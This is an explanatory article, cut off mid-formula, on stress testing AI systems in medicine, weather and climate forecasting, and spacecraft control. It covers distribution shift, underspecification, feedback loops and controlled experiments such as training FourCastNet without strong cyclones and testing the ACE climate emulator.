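# Stress testing AI in healthcare, climate modelling and space missions: what field use reveals that laboratory evaluation misses

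## What laboratory evaluation measures and where the three fields use AI

An operational stress test exposes an AI system to the conditions of real use, or to deliberate departures from its training conditions, to find where it fails. Hospitals, weather and climate centres and space agencies run such tests because a good score on stored data does not show what will happen once people or machines act on the system's output. For example, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the British public who discussed the same scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group using its usual methods did better than the people using the models.

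Those participants were volunteers following a script, not patients, and the models date from 2024. The drop also does not always appear. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to enter, which may partly explain why their results differ from the volunteers'.

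Laboratory evaluation means testing a system on stored data or in simulation, where its outputs affect nothing real. Developers usually use a held-out test, in which they set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. A model that has only memorised its training examples will score badly. But both parts of the dataset come from the same source. If every chest X-ray in it came from one hospital's scanners, even a perfect score doesn't show that the model works on images from other hospitals' scanners.

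Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Classical machine-learning theory assumes that both training and test data come from the same distribution, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out. A shift can also come from a change in the system that supplies a model's data. On 12 May 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) upgraded its physics-based forecasting system, the IFS, with stronger coupling between ocean and atmosphere and a new treatment of sea ice. ECMWF's learned forecasting model, the AIFS, starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of current conditions, so the upgrade changed its input even though the atmosphere was much the same as the day before. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for ways to adapt the AIFS's training.

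In a closed loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. ECMWF's AIFS predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a ten-day forecast is a chain of forty predictions and a small bias in the first affects all the others. ECMWF therefore trains the model first on single six-hour steps, then on chains of its own predictions up to 72 hours long, as *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes. In hospitals, when a model's alert leads a nurse to start fluids, the blood pressure that the model reads an hour later is partly a result of the alert. A held-out test scores each prediction on a stored input, so the model's outputs cannot affect its later inputs. For spacecraft, Lin and Logsdon (2026) conclude in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student review poster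 from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, that learned behaviour and closed-loop interactions make exhaustive testing impractical, and that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the whole autonomous system.

### What the systems take in, and who acts on the result

In medicine, a risk alert uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from a patient's record to score the chance that a condition such as sepsis is developing. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to go to the bedside. The outcome being predicted can be hard to define. Tonekaboni (2022) observes in *Silent trial protocol for evaluation of real-time models at the ICU* that nobody had previously quantified deterioration in intensive care, which makes the models hard to score. A proper evaluation has to cover safety, usability and whether staff can act on the alert, as well as accuracy.

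Image-reading AI takes in an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the retina and outputs a probability, a marked region, or an alert that moves the case up the radiologist's queue. Radiology accounted for about 81% of the 211 AI-enabled devices in an update from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The largest group, with 58 clearances, was software for processing and managing images. Language-model assistants take free text and return free text, either to a clinician or directly to a patient who may have nobody at hand to catch a mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only a subset of AI health applications as medical devices, so the rest reach their users without FDA device review.

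Learned weather forecasters take in a description of the whole atmosphere and return a later one. For the AIFS, *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, lists temperature, wind, humidity and related quantities at 13 pressure levels, along with surface values, rain and cloud cover, every six hours. In outline the calculation is simple:

next state = current state + f(current state, earlier states)

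where f is a neural network and everything hard is inside f. ECMWF put the first operational version into service on 25 February 2025, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) records. An ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, whose spread expresses how likely each outcome is, and ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature. It also runs faster than the physics-based system, by a factor of ten according to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. A second version of the AIFS, which ECMWF (2026) launched on the day of the IFS upgrade, adds waves and snow cover. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs its own learned global models, one of which combines AI and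 physics-based members in a single ensemble. Forecasters read these outputs and issue warnings, and the public and emergency services act on the warnings.

Climate emulators work in much the same way but imitate a physics-based climate model over years or centuries. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes one emulator, ACE, which takes in the state of the atmosphere and prescribed sea-surface temperatures, advances six hours at a time, and produced about 800 simulated years per day on one graphics processor. Researchers use this speed to simulate many versions of the same future period. A learned parameterisation has the narrower task of estimating, within a conventional climate model, processes too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation. It takes in the temperature, humidity and wind of a grid cell and returns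 the heating and moistening that the clouds would cause. The host model uses this output immediately, without anyone checking it first, and scientists and planners see only the accumulated result.

In space, onboard image analysis turns camera frames into labels or a decision about which images to keep, and the spacecraft's software acts on them before anyone on the ground has looked. A learned controller moves the craft itself. *LeLaR* (2025) reports on one that steered the small satellite InnoCube through pointing manoeuvres in orbit by turning readings of its orientation into commands to rotate it. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, which exposed it to the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on real hardware. Operators accept this loss of direct control, according to Lin and Logsdon, because signals to distant craft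 take time and the surroundings are uncertain.

### Why weather forecasting belongs with climate modelling

Researchers can check a weather forecast against observations within days, but they must wait decades to check a climate projection for 2080. Much of what they know about how learned models of the atmosphere behave therefore comes from weather forecasting, where checks are frequent, public and independent. Learned weather and climate models also share methods, including the six-hour time step, and very often training data.

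Most of that data is reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Observations are patchy, especially before satellites and over oceans, so a reanalysis combines them with a physical model of the atmosphere to fill the gaps, allowing for the uncertainty in each. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) calls the products "maps without gaps". The dominant one is ERA5, which gives hourly values from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes it as the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models.

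A reanalysis is partly a model's output, so it can differ from what instruments measured. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, compares records of Storm Egon, which crossed the Channel in January 2017. Instruments measured a top gust of 40.6 metres per second. ERA5 has 32.7, and its successor ERA6, which has a 14 km grid and will release its first data towards the end of 2027, has 38.7. A forecast that matched the measured gust exactly would therefore be scored as 7.9 metres per second too high against ERA5. A similar problem seems to arise with tropical cyclones. Beucler and colleagues find that learned models predict the storms' positions well but have difficulty with their strength, which is consistent with known biases in ERA5. NOAA (2025) found the same pattern in its own model, with better storm tracks five to six days ahead and somewhat worse intensities,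 although its developers had trained it on NOAA's analyses as well as ERA5.

Success with weather carries over only partly to climate. A climate projection estimates how the statistics of weather change when greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use change, and the historical record contains only one example of such a change, in which several of the causes rose together. Beucler and colleagues stress that a model with a smaller error over a few days can still have a larger bias over decades. Emulators can face a harder test against simulations of warmer climates held back from training, but passing it shows that the emulator reproduces the model it was trained to imitate, which may itself be wrong about the Earth. Nobody can verify physics-based models against a climate that has not happened either.

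### How the fields differ

Four points decide how much a field can learn from its own mistakes. Weather and climate need separate rows.

| | When an error becomes visible | Whether anyone can reverse it | How often real tests are possible | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hours for a missed emergency, years for a missed tumour | Sometimes; a false alarm more easily than a missed illness | Daily on live records; trials that alter care need ethical approval | Patients |
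| Weather forecasts | Within days | The next run replaces the forecast, but a missed warning stays missed | Several times a day, worldwide | People in the path of the weather |
| Climate projections | Decades | Hardly, once a city has built its sea wall | Never for the future climate; past records and other models stand in | Mostly people who come later |
| Space missions | Seconds to days, if contact holds | New software can fix some faults; a lost craft is gone | Rarely, and at high cost | Usually the mission and its owners; crews on crewed flights |

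Weather forecasting is clearly the easiest of the four to evaluate in use. ECMWF runs the AIFS beside the IFS every day and can score both against the weather that followed. Hospitals also see new patients around the clock, but treatment changes the outcomes that predictions are scored against. If an alert correctly predicts that a patient will collapse and staff prevent it, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. A spacecraft controller may have performed only a few manoeuvres on one satellite, and successes under mild conditions are weak evidence of how it would handle a tumbling craft with a failed sensor.

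### The basic measures

If 50 of the 1,000 patients in a ward will develop sepsis and an alert fires for 40 of those 50, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%. If it does not fire for 855 of the other 950 patients, its specificity, the share of non-cases for which it correctly does not fire, is 90%. Even with these respectable figures, only 40 of its 135 alarms are real, because it also fires for 95 people without sepsis. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore about 30%.

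Positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is. In a ward where 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, gives 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 7%. Nurses who answer about thirteen alarms to find one patient with sepsis may reasonably start responding more slowly.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the score at which the alert fires. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three well patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six pairs of one sick and one well patient, and the AUC is 0.83.

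AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk and 30 of them deteriorate, it is well calibrated at that level. If every score from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but patients labelled 30% would deteriorate 60% of the time. A doctor who treats only patients above a fixed risk would then miss many whose actual risk is above that threshold.

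Weather centres need measures for quantities as well as for yes-or-no events, and the measure used in training affects what a model forecasts. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a wind of 20 metres per second will strike one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 or 800, on average 400. A forecast of 10 for both towns always has an error of 200, which is lower on average even though the forecast describes an outcome that cannot occur. Beucler and colleagues attribute the smoothed storms in models that produce a single forecast to this effect.

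Ensembles allow a fairer score. ECMWF compares its learned and physics-based ensembles using the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves, counting each forecast's zero distance from itself. If the forecasts are 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 20, both averages are 2, so the score is 2 minus 1, or 1. A single forecast of 18 would score 2.

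### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about field behaviour comes from a range of settings, described here from most to least controlled. In held-out tests, many models can score equally well yet behave differently under new conditions, a problem called underspecification. In controlled stress tests, developers deliberately change something before release to see what fails. Climate modellers move from offline testing, which scores a learned component on stored inputs, to online testing, in which the component runs inside the climate model. External validation tests a finished model on data from an institution or period not used to build it. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines a silent trial as integrating a system into its intended operational setting without affecting patient care. The model runs on live data, but the people making decisions cannot see its output. Weather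 centres do much the same when they run a new forecasting system beside the old one before anyone relies on it. Space engineers test on ground hardware and then in orbit. Studies of clinicians and patients include the effects of users and the workplace, which can undermine a system that reads images well, as with diabetic eye screening in Thailand. Incident reports come from ordinary use, which no experimenter controls, and they usually don't record how often nothing went wrong.

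## Why a good test score can leave field behaviour undetermined

A held-out test estimates a model's average error on data from the same source as its training data. That estimate carries over to a new hospital or a running forecast only if the new data resemble the old, the model relies on patterns that still hold where the data differ, and its outputs don't change the inputs it later receives. Any of these conditions can fail while the test score stays the same.

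### Distribution shift

Let x stand for a model's input, such as a patient's record, and y for the true outcome. The model's prediction is f(x), and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The expected error is then

R = Σₓ P(x) · Σᵧ P(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Here P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how often each outcome occurs given that input. The inner sum is the average error on one kind of input, and the outer sum weights those averages by how common each kind is. A held-out score is a good estimate of R if there are many test cases, drawn independently from the same P.

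Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 70 and 20% of older ones. At the hospital that built it, 80% of patients are under 70, so its overall error is 8%. At a second hospital, only 40% are under 70, and the error is 14%. The model and the illness are the same, and only P(x) has changed. Suppose the second hospital also treats its older patients differently, so that similar records lead to different outcomes and the model's error among them rises to 30%. This change in P(y | x) raises the overall error to 20%.

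*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a rise like this into two terms. If Z₀ and Z₁ are the errors on each kind of input at the old and new hospitals, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over their patients, then

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first term is the effect of the different patients, and the second is the effect of the different relation between records and outcomes. In the example, each is 6 percentage points, but the split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the relation first, while keeping the old mix of patients, would attribute 2 points to the relation and 10 to the patients. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the two sets of errors on a mix of inputs common to both places. The split matters because the remedies differ. More older patients in the original training data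 might reduce the first term, but only outcomes from the second hospital can correct the second term.

Outcome rates can change too. If sepsis becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. In the earlier sepsis example, this cut the share of alarms that were real from about 30% to 7%, but the alert's overall error rate fell from 10.5% to 10.1%. A hospital that tracked only overall error would think the alert had improved, even though its nurses were answering far more false alarms for each real one.

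The choice of measure can also hide a shift in real records. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients a hospital would admit. When its developers ran it on records from the next six years, its AUC went from 0.860 to 0.875, so it ranked patients at least as well as before, but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is an optimistic baseline because it comes from the years on which the developers trained the model. Even so, someone who judged the model only by its AUC would have missed a problem that mattered for planning beds.

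### Underspecification

Imagine X-rays from a hospital where staff take a portable scanner to the sickest pneumonia patients. Every severe case in the training data shows a shadow on the lung, s, and a mark left by the portable scanner, m, and no other case shows either. A model predicts severity as

w·s + (1 − w)·m

Since s and m are equal in every image, any value of w gives perfect scores on both the training and the held-out data. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, a model with w = 1 still works, but a model with w = 0 classifies every patient as severe. More images from the first hospital would not distinguish the two models. The argument holds only if the two cues coincide in the training data, the training procedure does not favour the right one, and the new setting separates them.

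In large neural networks, the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it can settle choices that the training data leaves open. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They called a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, and argued that developers wrongly treat those models as interchangeable. In their basic experiment, they trained the same model several times, changing only the seed, and checked that the held-out scores matched. They then compared the models on stress tests. A shift in the data could alone explain an equal drop across all the models, but a wider spread between models than on the held-out test meant that the training data had left their behaviour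 open.

Four of the experiments were medical:

- **Retinal photographs.** Ten models that graded diabetic eye disease had similar held-out scores but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the comparison set. The statistical test for the difference in spread gave p = 0.007.
- **Skin conditions.** Models with similar overall accuracy varied more on some skin types than on others. For type IV, a moderately brown skin on the usual six-point scale, the test gave p = 0.03. This analysis was exploratory, and comparisons across several groups will often produce one such result by chance.
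- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen models read hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. They differed in the design of the network's cells as well as in the seed. On the ordinary test they scored between 34.59% and 36.61% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The researchers then altered the recorded times of day and the set of laboratory tests, which partly reflect how a hospital works and not how ill a patient is, and the models reacted differently.
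- **Genetic risk scores.** Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a developer can choose almost any one of them to stand for the group. The researchers built 1,000 predictors by making these choices at random. A predictor's rank among British participants said little about its rank among others, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

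The retinal result is the best medical evidence of the four that the seed alone has an effect, but it rests on ten models and one unfamiliar camera. The genetic result is clearer, but it concerns a deliberate random choice of variants. The Google Research article *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* distinguishes underspecification from better-known problems such as badly curated data, because behaviour can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with those problems.

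The paper reporting these experiments appeared in November 2020, with a journal version in 2022, and medical AI has changed a great deal since. Later work has found the same effect and measured its size more precisely. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers of medical images in groups of 50. Within a group, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of the models, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the best model in their group. Yet even without any distribution shift, the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network classifying blood cells to 50% for another classifying breast ultrasounds.

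The 50% figure needs careful interpretation because an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest. The models also may not have been equally good. In one breast-ultrasound group their accuracies differed by up to 16%, but there were too few data to show whether the gap was real. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that better models disagree less. A larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

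Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a patient's risk score varies when a model is retrained on the same data with different random seeds. In a simulation with 500 training patients, they retrained each model 100 times. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of a neural network's risk estimates spanned about 14 percentage points. A standard logistic regression with a deterministic fitting method was just as accurate and gave the same answer every time. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of drawing a new set of training patients, but in this simulation a new set produced a much wider span, 49 points.

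Unstable risk estimates don't always lead to unstable decisions. When Miller and Blume analysed records from a large heart-attack trial, the estimates varied most for patients at high risk of death. Most of these patients' estimates were so far above the 7% treatment threshold that the recommendation stayed the same.

The seed can also make comparisons between models misleading. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that two training runs of one medical-imaging model can differ significantly. A significant gap between two different models is therefore weaker evidence that either is better. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines the smallest stress test needed to decide between two models that fit the same data.

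### Feedback

When a model's output becomes its next input, as in ECMWF's chains of six-hour forecasts, errors can build up. Let e(n) be the error after n steps:

e(n+1) = a·e(n) + b

The one-step error b is the error the model adds at each step, even when its input is perfect. The factor a is how much each step grows or shrinks an error already in the input. A laboratory test that scores single steps on correct stored inputs starts with no error, so it measures b but provides no information about a.

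If a = 1.01, an existing error doubles about every 70 steps, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 70 times is about 2. If a = 0.99, the total error settles near b/(1 − a), which is 100b. Starting from a perfect input, the two cases develop like this:

| Steps | Error if a = 0.99 | Error if a = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b |
| 40 (ten days of six-hour steps) | about 33b | about 49b |
| 1,460 (one year) | about 100b | about 200 million b |

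Two models with identical one-step scores therefore end up in opposite situations, and even a ten-day test would show only a modest difference between them. This example does not model any real system. Real errors have many dimensions, the value of a changes with conditions, and physical limits would stop the growth long before the last figure in the table. Small differences also grow in the real atmosphere, so growth in a weather forecast is not necessarily a fault. The possibility that a short test misses growing errors matters most for learned components in coupled climate runs, which take far more steps than a forecast.

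In a hospital, when a correct alert leads to treatment that works, the alert looks like a false alarm. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure and appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

Retraining on those outcomes can make matters worse. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and that staff treat more intensively when the predicted risk p is higher, so that the observed rate is 40% − c·p. If each new version of the model learns the rate observed under the last one, then

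p(n+1) = 40% − c·p(n)

With c = 0.5, a first prediction of 40% leads to an observed rate of 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, staff treat less, and the rate rises to 30%. The predictions settle at about 27%. With c = 1, staff prevent every case the first model predicts, so the second model predicts no risk. Staff then stop treating, and the illness returns in full.

This equation has the same form as the error recursion, with a = −c. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed the general theory of predictions that influence their own targets and gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the usual condition, which is that the model's influence on outcomes must be small enough, and derives a recursion of this type for retrained predictions. Convergence does not guarantee a useful answer.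 The 27% in the example is the correct risk when staff act on the model, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate the danger.

Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9%, does not receive ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients, even if ECMO has since improved and could have saved some of them. Both of their cases are hypothetical, so they show how feedback can cause this problem but not how often it does.

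Once a model is in use, a drop in its measured accuracy can mean that the patients have changed or that the treatment is working. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes telling these apart as an unsolved problem and warns that updating a model may remove useful signals from it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) proposes one remedy, which is to keep collecting data on patients whose care doesn't involve the model. Those patients then go without any benefit the model brings.

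### How far the argument reaches

Nothing so far gives the probability that a model with a good score will fail, and classical theory doesn't either. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) explains that, under this theory, a model's accuracy can change by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions. If the two hospitals in the first example differ only in their patients' ages, that distance is 0.4 on one standard measure, so the theory would allow accuracy to change by up to 40 percentage points, although it actually changed by 6.

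Although a good test score doesn't guarantee good performance on shifted data, models that do better on held-out data often do better on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on ordinary image-recognition tasks, and scored them on both kinds of data. On many shifts, the two scores lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled the axes. For satellite images from later years, the fit had an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect line. The models could still lose a good deal of accuracy under the shift, even though their ranking generally stayed much the same.

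Their medical example was an exception. On slides of breast-cancer tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs of each model, so the random seed cannot fully explain it. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue caused much of the shift in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies conditions under which the relation can reverse, so that models with better held-out scores do worse on new data. In its experiments, this happened when the training data contained misleading cues and many wrong labels, and the models had fitted those labels.

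Some medical models keep their performance across sites. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* reports that a sepsis model in live use at three hospitals had AUCs between 86.9% and 88.5% at the end of the day of admission. Its developers had not yet tested how well it predicts sepsis within a set time before onset, a harder task that is more useful to a nurse.

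The same reasoning applies to field tests. A trial at one hospital samples only that hospital's patients, equipment and habits, so two models that perform equally well there can still perform differently at another. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or not, which would separate the model's effect from other changes, but they acknowledge doubts about whether results transfer between centres. Such trials can also take years, during which patients and treatments change. A short trial can miss feedback, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. For example, a trial that ends before the model is first retrained cannot detect feedback from training it on outcomes it helped to change.

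## Controlled stress tests before release

In the earlier example of the portable X-ray scanner, a single edited image can distinguish the two models that ordinary test images could not. If a developer erases the scanner's mark from an X-ray of a severe case, the model that relies on the shadow on the lung still classifies the patient as severe, but the model that relies on the mark does not.

In a controlled stress test, the developer changes one condition, holds everything else fixed, and attributes any change in performance to that condition. Holding everything else fixed is the hard part. If erasing a mark from an image leaves a smudge, the model may be reacting to the smudge, so a careful developer also tests an image with a similar smudge in an irrelevant spot. Changing the inputs of a finished model takes little time or computing power. Retraining the model on changed data takes far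 more, but it gives better evidence of what the model can learn from which examples.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Weather forecasting has an example of the expensive kind. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only on weaker tropical cyclones can forecast the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Weak and strong cyclones obey the same physics, so a model that had learned the physics might be able to forecast strong cyclones without having trained on any.

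They used NVIDIA's FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and trained five versions on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015:

| Version | What the researchers removed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Baseline |
| noTC | Every moment with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data | Main test |
| Rand | The same amount of data at random, but no Category 3–5 cyclones | Control for the smaller dataset |
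| noNA | Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic | Transfer between basins |
| noWP | Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific | Transfer between basins |

They trained five copies of each version with different random seeds and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each copy forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so every version produced 5,100 forecasts. The categories are approximate because the researchers defined them by central pressure in ERA5, which is lower in stronger storms. Storms below 988 hectopascals (hPa) counted as Category 3 or above, and those below 970 hPa as Category 5.

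The usual measures showed no problem with the noTC version. Its forecasts of global and tropical weather, and of Category 1 and 2 storms, were about as accurate as those of Full and Rand. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as Full did, but its forecasts of their strength were far too low. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from Full and from Rand showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

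The other storms followed the same pattern. When a noTC forecast started before the storm had passed 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then nearly stopped, close to the limit of the training data. When it started after that point, the predicted storm weakened. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable. A forecaster using this model would have seen a moderate storm and no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

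A lack of training data did not cause noTC's failure, because Rand had just as little and forecast the storms fairly well. Low pressure itself was not new to noTC either, because its training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues think those storms didn't help because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, and very low pressure in them goes with very strong wind. In storms at higher latitudes, the link between pressure and wind is much looser. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither Full's nor noTC's forecasts kept the balance between pressure and wind that real cyclones approximately obey, so a lack of balance cannot explain why only noTC failed.

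Transfer between oceans went better. The noNA and noWP versions each predicted strengthening for every test storm in the basin whose strong cyclones had been left out of their training data, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. Both versions were still worse than Full overall, possibly because they were trained on fewer strong storms. The Atlantic result was easier to achieve, since only about 9% of the cyclones removed for noTC were in the North Atlantic, against about 51% in the Western Pacific.

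The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet but weaker evidence about its successors. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was the first model of its kind that outsiders could train, and because newer ones take much more computing power to train. Even so, each of the 25 copies they needed took about seven days to train on four graphics processors. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. The limitation may be fixable. The conference abstract *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* reports that retraining on a few very rare events, generated by a physics-based model, can be enough for an AI model to forecast gray swans accurately.

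### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The cyclone experiment separates two abilities, extrapolation and translocation. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than anything similar in the training data. Translocation means forecasting an event that is new to one region by learning from similar events in others. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction to the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024.

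In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), ECMWF's AIFS also forecast the event. ECMWF's physics-based model did too, fairly accurately, so the storm does not show an advantage for AI.

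Dubai's 60 mm was a record for Dubai, but it was within the range of rainfall that GraphCast could produce elsewhere, so the forecast does not show that GraphCast can extrapolate. The training data included storms of the same type that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers also tested GraphCast on the five wettest such storms from 2020 to 2023, which peaked at roughly 90 to 100 mm. Its five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

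This is good evidence against extrapolation as the explanation, but the evidence for translocation is indirect. A direct test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions, but the researchers considered this too expensive. Instead, they calculated how much each part of the input affected the forecast of the next six hours of rain over Dubai, and found that inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some effect. This shows that the network combines information from distant places, but not that it learned about heavy rain from distant storms.

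Forecasts don't always miss extremes because the events are rare. FuXi's five-day forecast was too low, but its one-day forecast was 44 mm, well above the local record. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute most of the five-day error to smoothing, which grows with the length of the forecast. Smoothing could also have hidden some ability to extrapolate in GraphCast. One storm is too little evidence to settle the separate dispute over whether AI models generally do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather.

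As with Storm Egon's gusts, a score against ERA5 does not measure accuracy against instrument readings. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm of rain measured at Dubai Airport in 24 hours, although that figure covers a single point and a longer period than the 60 mm.

### Warming a climate emulator

Climate emulators have a version of the X-ray problem. In the historical record, sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together, so an emulator can fit the warming of the air by relying on either. Which one it relies on becomes important when researchers use it for experiments in which the two no longer rise together. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that in a physics-based model, warming the ocean warms the air near the surface even if CO2 stays at its pre-industrial level.

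Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, describe how earlier versions of the ACE emulator failed such tests. They had trained these versions on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model developed at NOAA, which also supplied the correct answers:

- **CO2 held at its 1979 level, with the ocean warming as observed.** The emulator's air temperature near the surface rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, because the model gave too much weight to CO2.
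- **The ocean 4 °C warmer, with CO2 unchanged.** The emulator predicted that the land would cool.
- **CO2 suddenly quadrupled.** A version connected to a simple ocean jumped almost at once to the climate that should have developed slowly. Its lower atmosphere had fully adjusted within about 90 days.

The same versions did well in scenarios where temperature and CO2 moved together, so a held-out test using only such scenarios would not have revealed the problem.

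To separate the two causes, Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine more times, for five years each. In every run the sea surface warmed steadily by 1 °C per year, while the CO2 concentration X changed at random:

X = 2ⁿ · X₀

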